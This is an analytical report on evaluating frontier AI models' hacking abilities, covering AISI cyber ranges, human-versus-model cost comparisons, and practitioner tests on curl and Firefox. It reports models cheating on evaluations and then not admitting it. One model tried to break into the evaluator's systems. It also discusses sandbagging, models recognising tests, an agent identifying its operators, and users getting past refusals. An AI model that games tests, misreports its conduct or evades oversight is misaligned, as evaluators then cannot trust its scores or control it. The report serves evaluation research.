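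The conclusion doesn't hold if the inputs change slightly. The 14-hour figure comes from the research paper, but AISI's April post gives 20 hours for the same range, which raises the human's cost to $2,500–3,800, about the same as the model's. The newer checkpoint that AISI tested in May succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. At $880 a run, that is about $1,470 per success, well below the human's cost.

The $880 figure is also too high for the test AISI ran. An Opus 4.6 attempt that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so an attempt of the same length would cost about $425, and an $880 attempt would use more than twice the token limit. This assumes that both models used a similar mix of input and output tokens, which developers price differently. At $425 a run, the model is cheaper than Bowley's 14-hour human even at the April success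 rate.

| Cost per run | Successes | Human time | Model's cost per success | Human's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $880 | 3 of 10 | 14 hours | $2,900–3,500 | $1,750–2,625 |
| $880 | 3 of 10 | 20 hours | $2,900–3,500 | $2,500–3,800 |
| $880 | 6 of 10 | 20 hours | $1,470 | $2,500–3,800 |
| $425 | 3 of 10 | 14 hours | $1,420 | $1,750–2,625 |
| $425 | 6 of 10 | 20 hours | $710 | $2,500–3,800 |

The model's costs are all uncertain because there were so few attempts. At $425 a run, the 95% interval for three successes in ten gives a cost per success of about $650 to $6,400, so the April data alone can't show whether the model or a human was cheaper. For the newer checkpoint, the range is about $480 to $1,600, entirely below Bowley's lowest figure for a human.

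Bowley also assumed that the human would succeed every time, which nobody has tested. His speed comparison treats the model's runs as if they had to happen one after another, but in a simulation someone can start ten copies at once and wait for the first to finish. Running ten copies would be riskier on a real network, where ten simultaneous intruders are easier to notice than one.

Prices also fall quickly. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, the older closed model whose range results it matched. A cost comparison like Bowley's can therefore be out of date within months. It is also weak evidence about costs on a defended network, where both the human and the model would need more time and would fail more often.

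### Measuring the human side

AISI's figures of 14 hours and 20 hours for The Last Ones are both estimates, and it reports no timed human attempts at the range. The gap between them is a sign of how uncertain such estimates are. Even among its narrower hacking tasks, AISI has timed experts on only a little over a third, and it warns that its estimates for the rest could be too high or too low.

A measured human baseline would need experienced attackers who had never seen the network. That excludes the people who built it, including SpecterOps, the security firm behind *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Each participant would start from the same point as the model, with the same tools and a fresh copy of the network, and would have several days to finish. The organisers would have to set a time limit in advance and count everyone who missed it, because averaging only the successful attempts would make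 humans look faster and more reliable than they are. They would also have to pay participants enough to keep going through the dull parts. At Bowley's rates, ten experts working 20 hours each would cost $25,000–38,000. With ten people, the margin of error would be as wide as it is with ten model runs, but the estimate would still be better than a guess.

The best direct comparison of people and AI agents comes from RAND, an American research organisation, though the human participants weren't experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the human part, a randomised trial commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, ranging from novices to technically skilled users, some with a background in security, attempted three simulated attacks. Only half could use AI models,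 such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Access to AI made little measurable difference. It raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. AI helped so little partly because of refusals. Half of the participants with AI access met a refusal, and 40% of those who did needed three or more further messages to get past it.

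RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been allowed eight hours. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, both publicly available. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

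This striking difference is stronger evidence than Bowley's calculation because RAND observed both the humans and the agents. But the agents used newer models than the participants had, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of letting the model act by itself. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. Most participants were not experts, so the result shows that an agent can outperform a novice with a chatbot, but it doesn't show that an agent can replace a professional.

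Skilled people may still be ahead of AI at hacking. In 2026, the training company Hack The Box ran a hacking contest that gave human and AI teams the same challenges. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the top human team solved more challenges than the top AI team. But 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents, so at that level it is becoming hard to find humans working without AI to use as a baseline.

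### Tests on defended systems

Sperisen and colleagues concluded that tests should include active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They warned that such tests cost more, are harder to build and give results that depend on the defenders' skill. A model might get past an inexperienced analyst working alone but fail against a bank's full security team, so a score against a defended network will mean little unless the testers also describe the defence.

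AISI had promised something similar in April, saying its ranges would have active monitoring, software that watches each machine for signs of attack, and staff or systems that respond in real time. In May it said it was adding active defences, but in July it still described its ranges as lacking both defenders and defensive tools. None of the posts AISI had listed by 26 October 2026 announces results from a fully defended range.

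The closest result to a test against active defenders is GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to finish Doing Life, the simulated network with antivirus software. Antivirus software can block malicious code, but it doesn't investigate alerts and shut out intruders as a security team would. OpenAI published the Doing Life result, so a developer could also be the first to publish scores from a network with active defenders.

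The delay is understandable. Ghanem said in early 2025 that a realistic range needs several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and monitoring like a real company's. The people who know how to build all this are usually busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing. An easier first step would be to install monitoring on the existing ranges and publish which attack steps triggered an alert, even if nobody responded. Readers could then see how early a competent defender might have noticed the attack.

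AISI has tested several models on a test copy of its own research platform, with the same defences as the live version. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, reports that the models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One found a five-step route for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

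A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials. The exercise provides better evidence about real networks than a range can, because AISI had not planted the flaws. It suggests that basic monitoring may not be enough and that more advanced monitoring can catch at least the clumsier actions. AISI doesn't report that anyone tried to stop the agent after an alert, so the exercise tested detection but not response. It also covers only one organisation, and AISI doesn't say how many attempts failed.

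Work on real systems also suggests that differences between models on simulated networks may not carry over. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government case study of AI in cyber defence, found that many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well when engineers gave them narrow tasks within a well-designed process. If the same is true of attacks, a skilled attacker using a slightly weaker model could do as well as a careless attacker using the best model.

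### Networks that nobody defends

Many small organisations have no defenders, so the objection that the simulated network lacks them doesn't apply to every real one. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, roughly the size of a small firm's network, and few firms of that size can pay someone to watch for alerts at night. For them, AISI's test may be fairly realistic. Bowley partly concedes this when he says that real networks aren't like the range, "at least they shouldn't be". Sperisen and colleagues went further and judged that unskilled novices would be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they couldn't already.

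This reply supports AISI's claim, which was about small, weakly defended systems. It gives much less support to the alarm among banks and financial regulators, whose networks have security teams. They still have some reason to worry, because a bank may depend on small suppliers without security teams.

The number of organisations the finding applies to is unknown. AISI hasn't published an estimate of how many real networks have flaws like those in The Last Ones. Counting unmonitored networks wouldn't be enough, because some of them are patched and well configured. A survey of how small firms patch, configure and monitor their systems would do more to answer this than another ten attempts on the same range. Meanwhile, AISI's advice to install updates, control access and keep logs is sensible for any small firm, whether or not its network resembles the range.

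## Errors in the tests: cheating, test recognition and computing limits

A score can be wrong even when the test network is perfectly realistic. It will be too high if the model reached the answer by cheating. It will be too low if the model failed because the testers stopped it too soon, it refused the task or one of its tools broke. If the model recognises that it is being tested, the score may be too high or too low.

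Cheating undermines claims that a model can do a task, and computing limits undermine claims that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task normally sets a lower bound on a model's ability. But a model that breaks into the scoring software has shown a different skill from the one the testers wanted to measure.

### How often models try to cheat

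AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, AISI ran each of five models 475 times and didn't prompt them to cheat.

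All five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.002 if the runs are independent), but the gaps between neighbours in the ranking could easily be. AISI found no sign that more capable models cheat more and thinks the details of training matter more than raw ability, but five models from two companies are too few to rule out a moderate trend.

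The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, got around network restrictions or probed the test software for the answer. Some guessed. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI said that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

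Asking the models about their conduct didn't help much. They didn't always admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often called the action permitted. Their written reasoning was no more reliable. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to write any. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

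AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because the automated monitor it used, a language model that reads the record of each run, may miss cases. AISI checked the monitor against examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand, to estimate how many it misses, but the published account doesn't give that estimate. The monitor can also flag innocent actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce this, but if many false alarms remain, the true rates could be lower than the published ones.

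### What this means for published scores

The study counts attempts to cheat, many of which presumably failed and so didn't inflate the model's score. The percentages therefore can't simply be subtracted from that score.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks and retrieves the flag 73 times. Reviewers find cheating in eight attempts, five of which produced a flag. There are at least three ways to report the result:

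| Treatment of the five cheated successes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 73 ÷ 100 | 73% |
| Count them as failures | 68 ÷ 100 | 68% |
| Discard those attempts | 68 ÷ 95 | 71.6% |

Without cheating, the model would have scored between 68% and 73%, depending on how many of the five tasks it could have solved honestly. Discarding those attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is probably too generous if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the five attempts again.

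Cheating that shifted a 73% score by a few points would change little, but it matters far more when a result rests on a small number of attempts. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts. If one of those completions had involved a decisive cheat, the count would fall to two. If all three had, AISI could not have called the model the first to finish the range.

Nothing AISI has published suggests that this happened. AISI says it reviews transcripts (the records of what a model did in each run) by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and that, to the best of its knowledge, no uncaught cheating has inflated the results. This assurance is meaningful, but it can't rule out cheating that the reviewers missed. AISI also doesn't say how many runs it had to rescore, or whether it used the automated monitor on the results it published in April. The assurance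 may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores, because OpenAI published them, not AISI.

No title in AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 announces a correction to an earlier score. AISI may have caught the problems before publication, as it says it did, but there may also be errors that nobody has found, or that AISI corrected on an old page without announcing it. After an incident in July in which agents acted on the live internet, AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

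AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that in the worst case it can invalidate results entirely.

### How token limits lower scores

Until late 2025, the token cap made little difference for many models because they got stuck early. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

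Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add five to six points. Each gain costs twice as much as the one before, but an average run at 50 million tokens still cost only about $10.

A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these matter most for judging whether a model could carry out a whole attack. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week's work would take billions. No model finished The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped its April test at 10 million, Mythos Preview would never have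 completed it, and readers might have concluded that it couldn't carry out the attack.

The cap also affects AISI's estimates of how fast abilities are growing. In its May post on the pace of progress, AISI kept to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare new models with old ones, and acknowledged that this understated what the new ones could do. It later estimated that raising the cap to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May, so the larger figure probably extends the fitted curve beyond the tasks AISI had. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the low cap, a trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.9 months. The choice of cap can therefore change the estimate by more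 than leaving out any single model did.

### Whether scores were still rising

In April, AISI observed that Mythos Preview was still making progress on the ranges when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and expected it to do better with more tokens. If so, the April results are a lower bound on the model's ability on the ranges.

The paper by McFadyen and colleagues partly supports this. On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. But the paper sets a low threshold for "still improving", a gain of one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, judged from the last doubling of the budget. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two extra successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would meet it. The result shows that the cap still mattered for every model, but not that any of them would have improved much with a larger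 budget.

On The Last Ones, the same paper found that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average but short of the full 32 steps. This does not necessarily conflict with AISI's April remark, which was about the older checkpoint. It fits less well with AISI's expectation in May that models, especially recent ones, would keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. The paper's data cover only five runs of this range per model, so a sixth might have changed the result. McFadyen and colleagues also used one simple arrangement of prompts and tools, and the model might progress further with a better one.

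The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. A low budget helps show what an attacker with little money could do, and a high one what a criminal group or a state could do. But many published scores don't come with a budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of AI models' scores on tests in other fields, such as mathematics and programming, and found that 69% didn't give a token limit and 56% didn't give the number of attempts per task. AISI does better, giving both for every model in the captions to its April charts.

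### When a model recognises a test

A model that detects that it is being tested might behave better than usual, deliberately perform below its ability (which researchers call sandbagging), or act more recklessly because it treats the situation as unreal.

In a hacking challenge, it is not much of a problem by itself if the model recognises that it is being tested. The request to find a hidden flag already makes this obvious, and a real attacker can also tell a model that the task is an exercise. The danger in a capability test is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, because a low score would then wrongly suggest that the model lacks the capability. AISI has run an experiment comparing ten ways of detecting sandbagging, but its published cyber scores don't include an estimate of how much sandbagging might have lowered them.

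Test recognition matters much more when testers want to know how a model will behave unprompted. The AI Security Institute tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research and found no instances of it. It warned that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. It also said it was still working on how to measure and reduce models' awareness of being tested.

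Evidence that models notice they are being tested comes mainly from Anthropic. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher in the scenarios that worry people most, such as those where a model might resist being shut down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model appeared more aware of tests than Opus 4.6. The 29% can't be used to adjust AISI's cyber results, because these were not hacking tests and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it.

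AISI has shown that an AI agent can work out who runs its test environment. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment examined what an agent could find out, not whether that knowledge changes its behaviour. To test that, AISI would have to give the same tasks to agents that had been told who was testing them and to agents that hadn't.

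The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would refuse to do to a real target. In some security tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. The cheating rates may similarly overstate how often a model would cheat in real use. A model that sees a hacking challenge as a game may treat the scoring software as a legitimate target too, yet follow the rules when it works for a paying customer.

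### Reading the transcripts

The most direct remedy is to read what the model did, which can show whether a test overstated or understated its ability. In an early case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI researchers reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use, both of which can make a capable model look weak.

Transcripts are hard to review by hand because there are so many of them. The 40,000 that AISI scanned after the July incident contained nearly four million messages, or about 100 each. One person spending five minutes on each transcript would need about 3,300 hours, almost two working years. But reviewers only need to read the successful runs to guard against an inflated score. If a model completed a range in three of ten attempts, a specialist could read those three runs in days. AISI could say in each report whether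 someone had read every successful run from start to finish.

Larger sets of transcripts require automated monitors. Anthropic used one to check whether its models had reached the internet during tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The process found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious. This result is encouraging but weak evidence of accuracy, because four out of four is statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually alike. A Claude model reviewing Claude's work may also miss the same problems.

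Monitors may also become less effective as models improve. AISI expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect, and says training models not to cheat would be the more fundamental fix. It doesn't expect that to be easy, since researchers reported the same behaviour in leading models more than a year earlier.

The AI Security Institute allows internet access in some cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. Cutting the connection would stop models from looking up solutions, but it would also make the test less like a real attack and could lower some scores achieved without cheating.

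### Deciding when to stop

Repeating runs reduces the effect of luck, but many repeats are wasted on tasks that a model always solves or always fails. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a free tool, optstop, that repeats a task until the estimate of its result is precise enough or no longer changes. In trials, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. When a model seems to succeed less than 1% of the time, the tool collects more data, because one rare success may be what the testers are looking for. It also logs why it stopped each time.

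The method, which Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* sets out in full, deals only with random error. If a model cheats every time, or the token cap always cuts it off at the same place, the method will quickly produce a precise but wrong answer. The trials used public tests of mathematics, science and writing, so the savings on long hacking tasks could be quite different. The method probably wouldn't have shortened AISI's range tests, since ten attempts leave far too much uncertainty to stop early. But AISI could use the runs saved on the easy challenges to make more attempts on the ranges.

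### What an outside reader can check

AISI's April post on Mythos Preview shows how many runs each model had, what the token cap was and whether the average was still rising when the runs ended, but it doesn't mention cheating. AISI's general assurance about its published results came three months later, and readers can't check it against the Mythos Preview runs.

AISI has released several of its tools, including optstop and two for analysing transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect. Other evaluators can use them to improve their own tests, but no one can use them to check AISI's tests without the transcripts.

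AISI could safely publish much more than it does. For each set of tasks, it could report the number of runs in which it found cheating, how it scored those runs and how often its monitor misses a known case. None of this would help an attacker. Publishing every transcript would be a mistake, because transcripts contain working attacks and the next model could look up the solutions to tasks that AISI wants to reuse. Instead, AISI could let a few vetted outsiders read a random sample of the successful runs and report how many they judged to be genuine. If they read 60 and found no cheating, the true share of cheated successes would very probably be below 5%.

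## What security practitioners found when they tested the claims on real software

Even with perfect scoring, AISI's tests would not have settled Anthropic's most alarming claim, that Mythos Preview finds and exploits unknown flaws in software that millions of people use. AISI tested the model on hacking challenges and simulated networks, where the designers had planted the weaknesses. The evidence on real software comes from maintainers, security companies and academics. It supports Anthropic most clearly on exploitation, because Mythos Preview beat every other model at turning known flaws into working attacks. The results conflict on how well it finds unknown flaws.

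### What AISI's result could confirm

Anthropic reported that the model found the 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, combined four vulnerabilities to break out of a web browser's protections, and, without human help, wrote an attack on FreeBSD, another operating system.

A CTF calls for some of the same skills as finding flaws in a browser, but the solver knows that a weakness exists, usually has little code to search, and gets a flag as proof of success. Someone examining a browser has millions of lines to search, may find nothing, and must work out which suspicious pieces of code are real flaws. AISI's ranges are even less like this work than CTFs are.

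AISI's result therefore made Anthropic's claim more plausible without confirming it. A model that failed expert CTFs would be unlikely to be able to write browser exploits, but passing them does not show that a model can search a large codebase well.

Some commentators read too much into the result. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that AISI's analysis supported Anthropic's claims that the model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) used AISI's scores to report that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, made the opposite mistake by treating the model's failures on the ranges as a reality check on Anthropic's announcement, though a model that gets stuck in a simulated office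 network may still have found a real bug in OpenBSD.

### One flaw in curl

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and its code runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed up for access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but the access never came. Someone who did have the model scanned the code for him instead. Stenberg described the result in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and, at more length, in an earlier post on the same blog.

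The scan covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were false alarms about documented behaviour, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

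Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He saw no evidence that the model was much better than these tools. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that curl is only one project.

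Stenberg sells support for curl, not a rival scanner, so he had little to gain commercially from playing down the model's abilities. But he has a personal stake, since he says he can't help taking criticism of curl personally, and a short list of flaws reflects well on his team.

But curl probably had many flaws that weren't on the short list. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. Because the project is so old, most of them were probably already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. If so, the scan missed most of what there was to find. This compares one scan with weeks of work by many researchers, often using AI tools of their own, so it can't show that another model would have done better in a single scan.

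### 271 flaws in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a very different experience. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to a statement by Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, that Willison reproduced. Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in total in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs found with AI as high severity, meaning that an attacker could exploit them just by getting a user to visit a malicious page.

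The other 152 fixes alone were seven times the usual monthly number. Some of them may also have come from Mythos Preview, since Mozilla kept using it after Firefox 150. But fixes were already rising before April. Security Boulevard put April's rate at five times March's, which implies about 85 fixes in March, four times the 2025 average.

Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* questioned the headline number because Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 150 has only 41 entries. Both counts can be right because Mozilla often groups many memory errors under one entry. Still, not every fix closes a separate way to take over someone's computer, and few of the bugs have a published exploit.

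Mozilla has an interest here too, since it had early access to the model and describes its work with Anthropic as a continuing collaboration. But its engineers had to fix all of these bugs and worked long days to do it, which they would hardly have done if they thought the bugs weren't real.

Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many security-sensitive bugs as the 22 Mozilla had earlier found with Claude Opus 4.6, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from the model. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* reports that Mozilla also credits its improved methods for directing the models and filtering their output. To separate the two effects, Mozilla would have to run Opus 4.6 with the improved methods on the same code.

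### Why the two results differ

Firefox is much bigger than curl, but size probably explains only part of why the model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and one in curl. If flaws were equally common per line and the model equally good at finding them, Firefox would need 271 times as many lines as curl. That is about 48 million, which is probably more than it has.

A browser is also more exposed than curl, which mostly transfers data. A browser runs code from any website a user visits, and it has to handle scripts, fonts, images and video that an attacker may have designed to break it.

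Curl had also had more AI scrutiny than Firefox. Several AI tools had already examined curl, whereas Mozilla had begun using Opus 4.6 on Firefox only in February. A new tool usually looks better on code that similar tools haven't yet examined. I expect this explanation to matter most to anyone deciding whether to scan their own software, since most projects have had less scrutiny than curl.

Mozilla also put in more effort, building a process around the model and having a security team to check the output, while curl had one scan run by one person. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because curl's team rejected four of the five vulnerabilities reported to it and nobody knows how that team would have classified Mozilla's 271.

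The two projects' results show that Mythos Preview can find many real flaws in a large, important program, but that it doesn't do so in every program. Neither project ran a controlled comparison, so the results don't establish how much better it is than earlier models.

### XBOW's tests on known flaws

XBOW sells automated security testing, in which AI agents try to hack a customer's systems. Anthropic invited the company to assess Mythos Preview before the announcement. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, called the model a major advance and said it was substantially better than earlier models at finding possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code.

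XBOW's main benchmark measures how many known vulnerabilities a model misses. Neither curl nor Mozilla could measure this, because nobody knows how many flaws their code still contains. In April, XBOW (2026) reported that GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. The miss rate had therefore already fallen by three-quarters among models outside Anthropic's restricted programme. One weakness of any such test is that the known vulnerabilities may have been in a model's training data.

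XBOW also qualified its praise. The Decoder reported that XBOW often preferred to give GPT-5.5 more time once it accounted for cost, and that it advised customers to use several models. Mythos Preview also scored lower on tasks that required judgement than on detection. Mark0 reported in *XBOW tests Anthropic's Mythos Preview for offensive security* that the model needed outside tools to check suspected flaws against a live website.

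Early access gives XBOW a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but XBOW also supplies the tools around the model, so it benefits if customers believe that no single model is enough. Its verdict was mixed, which is at least not what either interest alone would produce.

### Cheaper models, with and without hints

AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested whether cheaper models could analyse the flaws that Anthropic had chosen to advertise. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models AISLE tried recognised the FreeBSD flaw. One had 3.6 billion active parameters (the internal values it uses at each step), which is tiny by current standards. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning and another recovered part of it.

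But AISLE had already done the searching and gave each model the vulnerable function. It also explained where the untrusted data came from and, in the OpenBSD case, suggested thinking about what happens when a number grows too large and wraps around. Fort says the results are an upper limit on what the same models would achieve in an autonomous scan.

A more serious problem emerged when AISLE, challenged by a reader, gave the models the FreeBSD function with the flaw already fixed. They still reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs, a result AISLE deserves credit for publishing. A model that calls everything vulnerable would also flag the unfixed function every time, so the original eight out of eight is weak evidence of skill.

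Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, then tested models on the same two flaws without the hints. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes eight runs with each of five models, first on the whole file and then on the vulnerable function alone. The table compares Semgrep's results for two of the models with AISLE's. It counts Semgrep's FreeBSD runs if their main finding identified the right function and at least part of the mechanism, and its OpenBSD runs only if they identified all three parts of the flaw.

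| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | Function with context and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models fully, 1 partly |
| Semgrep | Function alone | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4: 8 of 8 runs each | Opus 4.6: 1 of 8 runs; GPT-5.4: none |
| Semgrep | Whole file | GPT-5.4: 2 of 8 runs; Opus 4.6: none | None |

Models did worse the more code they had to search. That supports Semgrep's argument that recognising a flaw someone has pointed out is much easier than discovering it.

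Semgrep's headline is too strong. It says that none of the models found the flaws without extremely revealing hints, but GPT-5.4 identified much of the FreeBSD flaw in two runs on the whole file. The write-up also wrongly says that DeepSeek R1 failed all eight runs on the FreeBSD function, when its detailed table lists several partial successes.

Semgrep also didn't run Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so the test doesn't show that it would have succeeded where the other models struggled. Eight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 37%, and Anthropic didn't limit itself to eight tries. In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), the company's founder put Anthropic's bill for finding a flaw and building an exploit in one project at $20,000. Someone with that budget could run a cheaper model thousands of times.

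AISLE pursued this idea in its next experiment, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A simple scanner sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, then has the model question its own findings several times. Given the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 found it in all three runs, compared with two of eight under Semgrep's plain prompt. The extra checking also helped with false alarms. Across six models, only one of 18 runs reported the flaw in the corrected code. However, AISLE knew what the flaw looked like when it designed these tests, and it had tuned the prompts for this general type of error.

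The scan of the full FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system) is better evidence, because nobody told the model where to look. It covered 7.5 million lines and produced hundreds of reports of suspected flaws. With help from coding assistants, AISLE examined only the 30 to 40 that its scanner ranked highest. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one new bug, and the project's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time. Because AISLE didn't check the remaining findings, nobody knows how many false alarms a maintainer would have to read for each real flaw.

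AISLE's central argument, that the system around a model matters more than the model, is also its sales pitch. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, its founder, Fort, claims that the company matches Mythos at finding zero-days. He points to public records that credit AISLE with 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed over three releases of OpenSSL, the widely used encryption software. Outsiders can check those credits, which makes them better evidence than a private benchmark. But they cover work since 2025 and don't show how hard Anthropic looked at the same code or what it has found but not yet disclosed. Fort doesn't claim that AISLE matches Mythos at writing exploits.

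Semgrep later got access to a Mythos model and tested it in August on four codebases with 144 known examples of one type of flaw (*We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, 2026). The flaw lets a user of a web application open someone else's data by changing an identifier. Mythos found 20 of the examples (13.9%) and placed 15th of 17 configurations, while Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. Of the flaws Mythos reported, 80% were real.

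This is a poor result for a model with such a reputation, but the test didn't isolate the model's ability. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep scored it by a different method from the others. The surrounding software can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in one set-up as in another. Semgrep sells such a set-up and acknowledges its interest in the comparison. The test also looked for mistakes in web applications' access rules, which have little in common with the memory errors that Mythos Preview became famous for finding.

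### From known flaws to working attacks

The evidence for a large advance is stronger on exploitation. Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd created ExploitBench, the set of Chrome vulnerabilities that AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3. It measures how far a model gets with each of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, from reaching the faulty code to crashing the program to running code of its choice. A program grades each attempt. Developers had already patched all 41 flaws, as Epoch AI notes, so the benchmark tests exploitation rather than the discovery of zero-days.

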